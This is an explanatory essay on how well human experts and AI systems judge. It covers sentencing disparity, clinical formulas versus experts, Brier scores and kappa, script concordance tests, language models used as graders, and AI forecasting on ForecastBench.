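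Judges also disagreed about what prison was for. One card described a bank robber under 25 who had no record and pleaded guilty. He had followed the lead of others in a robbery that seriously injured someone. Of the judges asked about him, 39 per cent mainly wanted to deter other people, 25 per cent to rehabilitate him and 18 per cent to deter him. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback found persuasive evidence that such differences in philosophy were the main source of unwarranted disparity in sentences before Congress introduced sentencing guidelines in the 1980s.

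TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* cautions that a difference between judges isn't necessarily unwarranted, since justice requires some discretion. A judge who favours rehabilitation may be as thoughtful as one who favours deterrence. They agree on the facts but value the outcomes differently, which Agrawal and colleagues would call a difference in judgement. But the court as a whole can be unreliable even if each judge is sensible, because a defendant gets whichever judge the court assigns him and may spend several more years in prison for a reason unrelated to anything he did.

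The invented cases probably exaggerate the problem. Clancy and colleagues warned that a real judge would have more than seven facts, and that their figures indicate disagreement but do not measure it precisely. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared real sentences given by judges with similar caseloads. In 1986–87, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17 per cent, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, under the new guidelines, the gap was 11 per cent, or 3.9 months. These figures leave out most pattern noise, because a judge who is harsh on robbers and lenient on fraudsters can have an ordinary average. Even so, the level noise was much smaller than in the interviews.

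In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and differences between judges grew again. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) compared judges with their colleagues in 30 cities. Crimbrary's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) quotes the Commission's conclusion that this growth slowed after 2011 but that the increased differences generally persisted, even within the same courthouse. The law can therefore make judges more consistent, though they lose some discretion.

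### The parole study

Clancy and colleagues didn't measure occasion noise, because each judge saw each case only once. The Conversation gives an example from fingerprint analysis, where the same analyst, looking at the same print with no other information, may declare a match on one occasion and an inconclusive result on another.

The most famous example is much less certain. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Prisoners who appeared at the start of a session succeeded about 65 per cent of the time. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session, then returned to about 65 per cent after the judges stopped to eat. Many readers concluded that judges are more likely to refuse parole when they are hungry or tired.

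That conclusion requires the cases just before a break to resemble those just after it. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that they didn't. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last. Those prisoners won 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation.

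Andreas Glöckner raised another difficulty in 2016. Favourable rulings take longer than unfavourable ones, so if judges avoid starting a long case when a break is near, most of the cases they hear just before it will end in refusal, even if the judges are not hungry. His simulations showed that such planning could produce part of the decline in favourable rulings.

The size of the effect should also have made readers suspicious. If missing a snack could reduce a prisoner's chances from 65 per cent to almost nothing, lawyers would have noticed long ago and tried to get their cases heard just after a break. Judges may well be somewhat harsher when tired, but we can't tell from this study by how much.

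### Experts against formulas

The noise in expert judgement matters more because simple statistical formulas have often predicted better than experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared such formulas with human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, in predicting outcomes such as academic success, violence and reoffending. A typical formula gives each of a few facts a fixed weight and adds up the results. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

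In 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he calculated the weights on the 11 test scales that best reproduced the clinician's own decisions. On new cases, a model using these weights was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on.

The model was built entirely from the clinician's judgements, so it contained no extra knowledge of mental illness. But it always gave the same answer to the same scores. Kahneman and Klein consider noise in the clinicians' judgements the only plausible explanation for the model's greater accuracy. The model may also have gained a little because a simple weighted sum leaves out any elaborate theories that the clinician mistakenly applied to certain patients. Either way, the clinicians would have done better to follow their own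 usual policy mechanically.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 comparisons of expert judgement with formulas in psychology and medicine. According to Kahneman and Klein, formulas were better in 63, experts were better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate.

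Experts did as well as the formulas in nearly half the comparisons, and even with an advantage of 10 per cent, the formulas still made many mistakes. People also had to choose which facts the formulas should contain, and often an expert had to observe those facts. But a formula that matches an expert is usually much cheaper, and where formulas do better, relying on the expert's judgement instead means accepting more errors.

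For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected experts' long-term predictions of political and economic events and compared them with what happened. According to Kahneman and Klein, these highly educated specialists were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Tetlock also found that they did worse than crude rules that extrapolated from recent trends.

Kahneman and Klein infer that the task is impossible because history depends on accidents. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The inference goes too far, because if experts and amateurs do equally well, expertise didn't help, but both groups might still be doing better than chance. Tetlock's extrapolation rules captured some regularities that the experts had missed or used inconsistently.

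Kahneman and Klein explain the general pattern by the strength of the available clues. People usually find a strong clue when feedback is quick. Statistical analysis is better at detecting weak clues, and a formula then gives them the same weight every time. Kahneman and Klein consider personal loans a good case for formulas, because few borrowers default and no single fact identifies those who will. They think formulas also do better at the opposite extreme, where a task is so predictable that the main danger is a lapse of attention, as with the automatic trains at airports.

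### The broken leg

Meehl himself described the best reason to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because hardly anyone in the data had one, but any sensible person would change the prediction. In the interview with Frueh, Kahneman agreed that a system should make room for such "deal-breakers". He was more worried about facts that merely feel important, because people give them too much weight.

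The doctor with the 84-year-old patient might think the blow to the head is a "broken leg", a relevant fact that the formula leaves out. If a standard score for bleeding risk ignores the blow, the doctor has a reason to raise her estimate of that risk. The patient's fear of a nursing home matters to the decision, but it is no reason to change the estimate.

Overrides need to be surprisingly well chosen to help. Suppose a formula gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no predictions right, and a person reviews them all and reverses ten. If the formula was wrong in seven of the ten, the reviewer corrects seven predictions and spoils three, so the total rises to 84. If it was wrong in only three, the total falls to 76, even though the reviewer caught more errors than the two that picking cases at random would catch on average. To break even, the reviewer must pick cases in which the formula is wrong half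 the time, although it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall.

No single figure measures how often people manage this, but the evidence is discouraging. The clinicians in Meehl's review could see facts that the formulas omitted, so they could have noticed broken legs, but the formulas still did better. Either broken legs were rare or the clinicians saw them where there were none. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied 15 firms that tested applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations hired employees who left sooner.

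This supports allowing overrides for reasons as plain as a broken leg, and recording how those overrides turn out. A manager who knows that an applicant has just accepted another job has that sort of reason, but a manager who only has a bad feeling about him probably doesn't.

### When a rule of thumb is enough

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks researchers have been too hard on human judgement. In his view, people do well with simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, because these rules suit the environments where people use them. He also thinks ignoring information is not always a fault.

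Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the American students answered correctly. All the German students did, although many had never heard of San Antonio. Those students could choose the city they recognised, which works because people hear more about large cities. The Americans recognised both and had to rely on other knowledge. This result comes from one well-chosen question, and recognition would be a poor guide to which of two cities has cleaner water.

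Gigerenzer's broader evidence comes from tests of a rule called "take the best". To decide which of two options scores higher on something, we look at the most informative clue and choose the option it favours. If it favours neither, we move on to the next clue. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested this rule in 1999 on 20 sets of data, including house prices and school drop-out rates. Multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, was slightly more accurate on the data used to fit it, with 77 per cent correct against 75, but on new data the simple rule was more accurate, with 71 per cent against 68.

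The error equation helps explain how a rule can predict better by ignoring information. A regression fitted to a small sample would have different weights if the sample were different, which adds something like noise to its predictions. A simple rule is more biased, because it ignores clues that matter, but it varies less from sample to sample. If the reduction in noise outweighs the extra bias, the simple rule has the lower total error.

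This result is less of a challenge to Meehl than it may seem, since his formulas were simple too. It shows that simple rules can work well, but not that people apply them consistently or know which one to use. Someone who prefers formulas could accept everything Gigerenzer says about "take the best", write the rule down and have a clerk or a computer apply it. To defend human judgement, Gigerenzer must also argue that people are good at choosing the right rule, which depends on what their experience has taught them.

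### What experience teaches

Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposite views on this question. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict his performance. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet Kahneman felt just as confident about the next candidate. Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting crews, who make good decisions in moments. He had expected them to compare two options, but they usually considered only one. A commander recognised the type of fire, thought of an action that suited it and imagined carrying it out. He looked for another option only if he foresaw a problem.

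The two psychologists spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. They adopted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern in memory, and the pattern supplies the answer. This works only if the environment contains reliable clues and the expert has had enough practice to learn them, with quick, clear feedback.

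Nurses who care for newborn babies meet both conditions. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. The researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the clues they were using. Some of these clues hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

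Other kinds of experience produce confidence without skill. Kahneman told Frueh that underwriters never find out whether they set the right premium, but still become surer of themselves over the years. He thinks this happens because they begin to agree with their own earlier decisions. Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century physician often suspected that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he was often right. He examined patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease.

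| Task | Are there reliable clues? | Does feedback teach them? | What experience tends to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a burning house will collapse | Yes | Yes, over many fires | Skill |
| Playing poker | Yes, but they only shift the odds | Yes, over many hands | Skill, with frequent losses |
| Pricing an unusual insurance policy | Probably some | Hardly at all | Confidence |
| Forecasting politics years ahead | Very few | Late and ambiguous | Confidence |
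| Predicting typhoid with unwashed hands | The apparent ones mislead | It rewards the mistake | Confidence in a false theory |

Much of the evidence for skilled intuition is weaker than the evidence against it. Researchers who admire experts usually identify them by asking the experts' colleagues, and seldom have a count of the experts' errors. The nurses caught infections early, but to judge their reliability we would also need to know how often they raised false alarms. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that experienced clinicians could be better than beginners and still do worse than a formula. So meeting their two conditions is a reason to take an intuition seriously, but another method could still do better.

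The conditions apply to individual tasks rather than whole professions. James Shanteau reviewed research on many occupations and found that astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail.

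People can therefore have real judgement even though they can only draw on what they have experienced. A fire commander who has spent twenty years on house fires may misread a fire in a skyscraper whose steel supports have lost their heat shielding. That mistake would show where his judgement stops being reliable, without showing that he had been guessing in the house fires. The same reasoning applies to a machine that does well on cases like those in its training data and badly on others.

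An expert who knew where this boundary lay could ask for help on reaching it, and some do. Structural engineers and weather forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their field, and Kahneman and Klein suggest that they learned this from clear feedback and direct consequences for errors. Good physicians sometimes notice that a patient fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. But people can't reliably tell a skilled intuition from a lucky or mistaken one by how it feels. Confidence depends largely on whether the available information forms a consistent story, and a few flimsy facts can easily form one, so the commander outside the skyscraper may feel as sure as he did at his last house fire.

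## How can judgement be measured?

Since confidence is a poor guide, we have to check people's conclusions against something else. We can check a forecast against what happens later. For a diagnosis that no test can confirm, we may have only other doctors' opinions. For some decisions, such as whether the 84-year-old woman should take a blood thinner, even the experts may disagree.

### Checking against what happens

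Suppose Dr Adams and Dr Baker both estimate each of five patients' chance of falling within a year. Two of the patients fall. For each estimate, we count a fall as 1 and no fall as 0, subtract this outcome from the doctor's probability, and square the difference.

| Patient | Fell? | Adams | Squared error | Baker | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |
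| 3 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 4 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 5 | No | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Average | | | 0.124 | | 0.204 |

The average is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For *N* forecasts with probabilities *p*ᵢ and outcomes *o*ᵢ, it is:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

This score is the mean squared error again, applied to probabilities. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Baker was closer than Adams on four of the five patients, but Adams has the better score because Baker was certain that the fifth patient would fall, and that patient did not.

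Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. If a doctor believes that the chance of a fall is *q* but says *p*, her expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

Five patients are too few to measure calibration, so suppose there are 100, of whom 40 fall. Dr Clark says 40 per cent for everyone. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't show which patients need a handrail, and he scores 0.24. Adams says 70 per cent for 50 patients, of whom 35 fall, and 10 per cent for the rest, of whom 5 fall. She is also perfectly calibrated, and she scores 0.15. Baker sorts the patients into the same two groups as Adams but says 90 per cent and 0 per cent. He scores 0.175, which we can break down as follows:

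Brier score = uncertainty − separation + miscalibration

0.175 = 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.025

The uncertainty is Clark's score for giving everyone the average. The separation is 0.3², because the rate of falls in each group is 30 percentage points away from that average. The miscalibration is the average of 0.2² and 0.1², the squared gaps between Baker's predictions and the actual rate of falls in each group. Baker could match Adams by making his predictions less extreme, but Clark would have to learn who is more likely to fall.

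Measuring judgement by outcomes can still mislead. Brier scores can be compared only when forecasters answer the same questions. If 1 patient in 100 has a disease, someone who always says 1 per cent scores about 0.01 without knowing anything about the patients. Forecasts can also change outcomes. If Adams predicts a fall and the patient's son then fits a handrail, a good forecast may look wrong. And if a doctor withholds a blood thinner, nobody can know whether it would have caused a bleed.

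Language models are harder to test because their training data may contain the answers, whether to forecasting or exam questions. A model that "forecasts" last year's election may just remember the result. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three models on a Polish exam that qualifies lawyers to decide disputes over public contracts. With a legal search system, GPT-4.1 scored 88.4 per cent on multiple-choice questions from earlier years but only 74 per cent on the new paper. It may have seen the old questions, but the researchers had also tuned their search system on them, and they suspect that the new questions were harder. Without the search system, the score fell only from 77.9 to 72 per cent, a small drop for a paper of 50 questions, so memory probably explains little of the difference. Still, the old papers alone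 would have given too high an estimate of the model's performance on the new one.

### Checking against experts

Often no outcome will settle the matter, and researchers compare answers with those of experts. Suppose two radiologists each call 70 of 100 scans abnormal, and they agree on 80 of the scans. Some of that agreement is luck. If each had assigned the label "abnormal" at random to 70 per cent of scans, both would have said "abnormal" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent and "normal" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent, so they would have agreed on 58 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they achieved. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then:

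κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. But when one answer is rare, kappa can be low even if the raters usually agree. If two radiologists each call 95 of 100 scans normal and agree on 92, chance agreement is 90.5 per cent and kappa is only 0.16.

Low agreement among experts also undermines any answer key based on their opinions. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts classified 85 exam questions by the kind of thinking each required. All three agreed on 11 questions, two agreed on 57, and none agreed on 17. Their kappa, in a version for several raters, was 0.12. The researchers then derived a "consensus" from these experts and used it to assess language models, so a model that departed from it may not have been wrong.

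Uncertain labels can also make a machine appear to perform at a human level, according to earlier work cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). If the experts who label the cases agree with each other on only 60 per cent of them, a machine that agrees with the experts on 60 per cent seems as good as an expert, although all of them may often be guessing.

Even a panel that agrees can be wrong, since its members may have learned the same mistakes from the same textbooks. Suppose a panel gives the right answer to 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions. A system that answered all 100 correctly would agree with the panel on only 80, while a system that made the same mistakes as the panel would agree on all 100. A test of agreement can therefore show that a system matches experts, but not that it outperforms them.

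### How a new fact should change an opinion

Examiners usually consider a multiple-choice question faulty if experts disagree about the answer. Excluding such questions makes marking easier, but it removes many of the cases that need judgement. Exam cases are also tidier than real ones. Karp and colleagues note that the Polish exam clearly indicated the relevant facts and often omitted irrelevant ones, so candidates didn't have to work out which facts mattered. This may inflate AI systems' scores in particular. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that language models are improving at diagnosis when they have comprehensive information, but still do poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information is missing.

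Medical schools use the script concordance test, which deliberately includes uncertain cases. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to write one. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new fact. For example, a doctor is thinking of prescribing a blood thinner and then learns that the patient hit her head in her latest fall. The candidate rates the effect of the new fact on a scale from −2 (the treatment is strongly contraindicated) through 0 (the fact makes no difference) to +2 (the treatment is strongly indicated).

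A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions individually. An answer's credit is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If 15 choose −2, two choose −1 and one chooses 0, a candidate gets 1 point for −2, 0.13 for −1, 0.07 for 0 and nothing for a positive answer. Fournier and colleagues recommend at least 15 panel members for important exams, and find little benefit in having more than 20.

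Some evidence supports the test. *Construct validity of script concordance testing* found that scores rose with clinical experience, as they should if the test measures something doctors learn from patients. But scores may also rise because experience teaches doctors to think alike. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, acknowledges that scores show agreement with expert opinion, not with an external standard.

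The scoring also has stranger problems. If eight panel members choose −1 and seven choose +1, a candidate gets full marks for saying the fact counts against the treatment, 0.88 for saying it counts in favour, and nothing for saying it makes no difference. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) report in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test* that extreme answers also tend to earn less credit than answers near the middle. They reanalysed the results of an earlier test and found that someone who chose 0 for every question would have outscored most people who used the scale properly.

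Researchers now test language models on such questions, including a set of 750 described in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that models often did worse than senior residents "because of overconfidence". If that means they chose −2 and +2 too often, they may have overreacted to new facts. But the scoring would have lowered their marks for extreme answers either way, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap was due to poor reasoning.

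The scoring rule can also change how good a model looks. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared models with an expert panel on difficult breast cancer cases. Agreement on the first choice was 54 to 64 per cent. It rose to between 77 and 89 per cent when the researchers counted the top two choices and left out questions with only two options.

### When nobody agrees on the answer

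When a decision has no outcome that would settle it and no expert consensus, one approach is a blind comparison. A geriatrician and a language model each write a care plan for the 84-year-old woman, and reviewers choose between the plans without knowing who wrote which. This stops them from favouring humans or machines as such, but they may still favour good prose. In the written part of the Polish exam, the models had to draft a ruling, and at first glance the drafts looked legally valid even to the examining committee. On closer reading, the committee gave the best draft, by GPT-4.1, 37 marks out of 100 and found that it discussed a problem that didn't exist in the case. Hurried reviewers in a blind comparison might have judged the drafts very differently. Someone must also decide whose preference counts, since the patient and a panel of geriatricians might choose different plans.

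Another approach is to assess the reasoning. German law exams do this in a way Kant would have recognised, because they test "subsumption", the application of a rule to a case. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a student names the rule that might apply, defines its elements, shows whether the facts satisfy each element, and only then states the result. In its marking scheme, 90 of the 100 marks depend on these steps. The Polish examiners likewise cared much less about who won the case than about how the candidate applied the law.

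But people also disagree about the quality of reasoning. Nagl and colleagues cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by 6.47 points on average. Written reasons may also have little to do with how someone reached a conclusion. The nurses who noticed infections in newborn babies couldn't at first explain how they knew, so they might have failed an exam that asked them to explain. A fluent person or model can also decide first and invent good reasons afterwards.

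The remaining approach is to assign cases at random to different decision-makers and compare how people fare over several years. For frail patients, researchers could count strokes, bleeds and moves to nursing homes, and ask the patients whether they were content with their treatment. Somebody would still have to decide how bad each outcome was, but how well a decision-maker writes wouldn't affect the count. However, chance has a large influence on results from small samples. Suppose 10 in 100 patients come to serious harm under a doctor's decisions, and 8 in 100 under a machine's. Researchers would need about 3,200 patients in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Following them would take several years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

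### Language models as graders

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to grade answers. The model receives a question, an answer and some criteria, often with a reference solution, and gives a score. Alternatively, it compares two answers and chooses the better one. Both tasks require judgement, so researchers need to measure how well the model grades before they can trust its results.

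The best recent graders do well when the criteria are clear. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers to factual questions into three categories and agreed with human annotators on 90 to 93 per cent of them, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.88. For all four models, it marked slightly more answers as complete than the annotators did. The difference was 2 percentage points for its own answers and 0.9 to 1.5 for the others, a gap too small to prove favouritism. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites other evidence that graders recognise and favour their own writing, perhaps because they favour familiar text in general.

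Judgement is harder to measure in matters of taste. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders in March and April 2026. On one set of comparisons between chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human experts 84.9 per cent of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for such gaps, can't explain all of this one. By the formula for kappa, it would require 69 per cent agreement by luck, and two equally common answers would produce only 50 per cent. Ties may also contribute, because the percentage leaves out cases that people called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them.

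Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 on problems with objectively correct answers, compared with 0.49 on the chatbot comparisons. Part of that difference may be due to how ties were treated, and people also disagree with each other about which chatbot answer is better. Even so, graders seem to be most dependable when marking requires the least judgement.

Norman and colleagues also showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a fair grader should choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, missed that rate by 19 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 0.5. Qwen and Gemini gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, but a grader that always chose the first answer would also be perfectly consistent, and its verdicts would be useless. The graders had a negligible preference for longer answers, although earlier research had found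 a considerable one.

In a legal example, Karp and colleagues asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to grade the three rulings using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model that wrote the ruling | Examining committee | GPT-4o as grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

The committee gave all three models 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28. GPT-4o was far too generous and barely distinguished weak attempts from hopeless ones. Three rulings are a very small sample, and newer graders have done better. Nagl and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to mark 45 solutions to German law problems, each of which also had three blind human reviews. Its marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' marks and a kappa of 0.60. Two of the six graders they tried did well enough to replace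 a single reviewer on human-written solutions, but researchers mostly want graders to mark the work of other models.

A high correlation can hide a bias, because a grader that gave every answer 50 marks more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, three older models rated responses 0.6 to 0.9 points higher than experts did on a seven-point scale. AI graders can also be too strict, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites research in which they gave essays lower marks than people did.

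Averaging several graders helps only with errors they don't share. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, the verdicts of three graders from different companies correlated at 0.87 with the average expert rating, while a typical expert's ratings correlated at 0.82 with the average of the other experts. But the graders were supposed to rate four separate qualities, including fluency and relevance, and their ratings of one quality correlated almost as well, at 0.85, with the experts' ratings of the others, so they were mostly giving an overall impression. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a study of more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate ones tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies. A grader may therefore miss a mistake because it would have made the same one.

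These comparisons can also rely on very few people. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found that the better automated graders agreed closely with human assessments on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contained personal information. But a single person supplied the human answers, so the study can't show whether other people would have answered the same way.

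### What makes a comparison fair?

To find out whether a person or a machine has better judgement, researchers should give both the same cases, information, tools and time, and have the same graders mark their answers blind. Few studies do all of this. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* criticises a prominent comparison of an AI system with doctors because, in five of its six experiments, the doctors' scores came from earlier publications, which used different cases and graders. If the earlier cases were harder or the earlier graders stricter, the system would look better than it was.

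Unequal information can favour either side. NEJM Journal Watch describes a Google study in which the AI system received only the history of a patient's illness, while the doctors also received test results. The system did better despite this disadvantage, which makes the result more impressive. In the Polish exam, the models could search the law and earlier rulings, while the human candidates relied on what they knew. The examiners thought that a person with the same access would have got every multiple-choice question right. Nagl and colleagues gave people legal databases and two hours per problem, but gave the models no search tools.

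Claude 4 Sonnet submitted only 30 of the 50 answers in the Polish multiple-choice test within the time limit, because its provider restricted how quickly the researchers could send requests. It got 20 right, which is 40 per cent of the whole test or 67 per cent of the questions it answered. The first figure matters to someone who needs the system to finish within an hour, and the second to someone who wants to know how much law it can apply.

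A fair comparison does not always require identical conditions. A hospital choosing between a doctor and an AI system should test each with the tools, time and colleagues they would have at work, even if these differ. A study of skill alone would need to give both the same conditions. Either kind of study can be fair, but it has to specify the conditions.

It also has to specify the comparator, the person, team or existing practice that researchers compare the system with. The people who solved the German law problems were mostly students, so a model that beat them might still do worse than an experienced judge. The right comparator is usually whoever would otherwise make the decision. For the 84-year-old woman, that might be a leading geriatrician, her own doctor with ten minutes to spare, or nobody until an appointment in six weeks. A system could be worse than the geriatrician and still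 be much better than waiting six weeks for a decision.

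## How do AI systems compare with experts in forecasting, medicine and law?

Forecasting allows the cleanest comparison between people and machines, because nobody can look up the answers in advance and the outcome eventually shows who was right. Doctors and judges make forecasts too, but they also have to decide what to do, and often nothing that happens later shows whether they decided well.

### Superforecasters and ForecastBench

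The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems and superforecasters, who are among the most accurate forecasters known, estimate the probability of future events. Half the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from statistics such as share prices and interest rates. The other half are "market questions", which come from websites where people bet on events or publish predictions. In 2024 the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model.

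The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system, which ranked first, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters the results. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning and gives the final probability. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On dataset questions alone, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

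"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". FRI tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, and got a p-value of 0.41. A gap as large as the one observed would often arise by luck between two equally good forecasters, or if one were slightly better. FRI thinks the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones since. FRI therefore has to adjust for difficulty. For each market question, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, gives the figures. Events had settled 57 of the superforecasters' market questions by August 2026. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on these, and the market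 price averaged 0.1003:

adjusted score = 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

Cassi's system scored −0.0220, where lower is better. But its 95 per cent interval, from −0.0403 to −0.0055, largely overlaps with the superforecasters' interval, from −0.0354 to −0.0016.

ForecastBench then adds the average difficulty of all its market questions, which was 0.0769 in August, and converts the result to a scale. A perfect forecaster gets 100 on this scale, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 50. For the superforecasters, the calculation is:

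100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) ≈ 75.6

Cassi's system scored 76.6. The superforecasters' score was 80.3 in April and later fell, although they had made no new forecasts, because the pool of questions had become harder. Readers who compare leaderboards from different months may therefore wrongly conclude that a forecaster's performance got worse.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises further objections. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its points are strong. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, but here they worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Answering some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, also seems to require a database more than judgement. FRI acknowledged that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes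 less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### Copying the market

Both the people and the models could see a recent market price for each market question. Dominus calculates that anyone who submitted this price as their forecast would get about 70.9 on the ForecastBench scale. Of the 527 entries with enough settled questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None reliably beat it after a correction for the lucky results expected from so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beats the price if tested on its own. Dominus considers testing them separately fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

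FRI also ran its own simpler models with and without the price. Without the price, they typically scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50 per cent every time. With it they scored 68.1, still less than they would have scored by copying it. This shows that a respectable score on market questions can come mostly from information in the question. It doesn't show how well Cassi's system would do without the price, because FRI's models lacked that system's search tools.

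Some models do copy the prices they are shown. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes FRI's finding that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. On 26 of 122 questions, it gave the exact price. Copying can be sensible, as when a person who knows little about a question trusts a well-informed crowd. But it adds nothing when the crowd is wrong, which is when a client would most want a forecaster's judgement.

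Dominus found that half the market questions were priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent, so traders considered them nearly settled. A test using only questions that traders were unsure about would be smaller but would reveal more about judgement.

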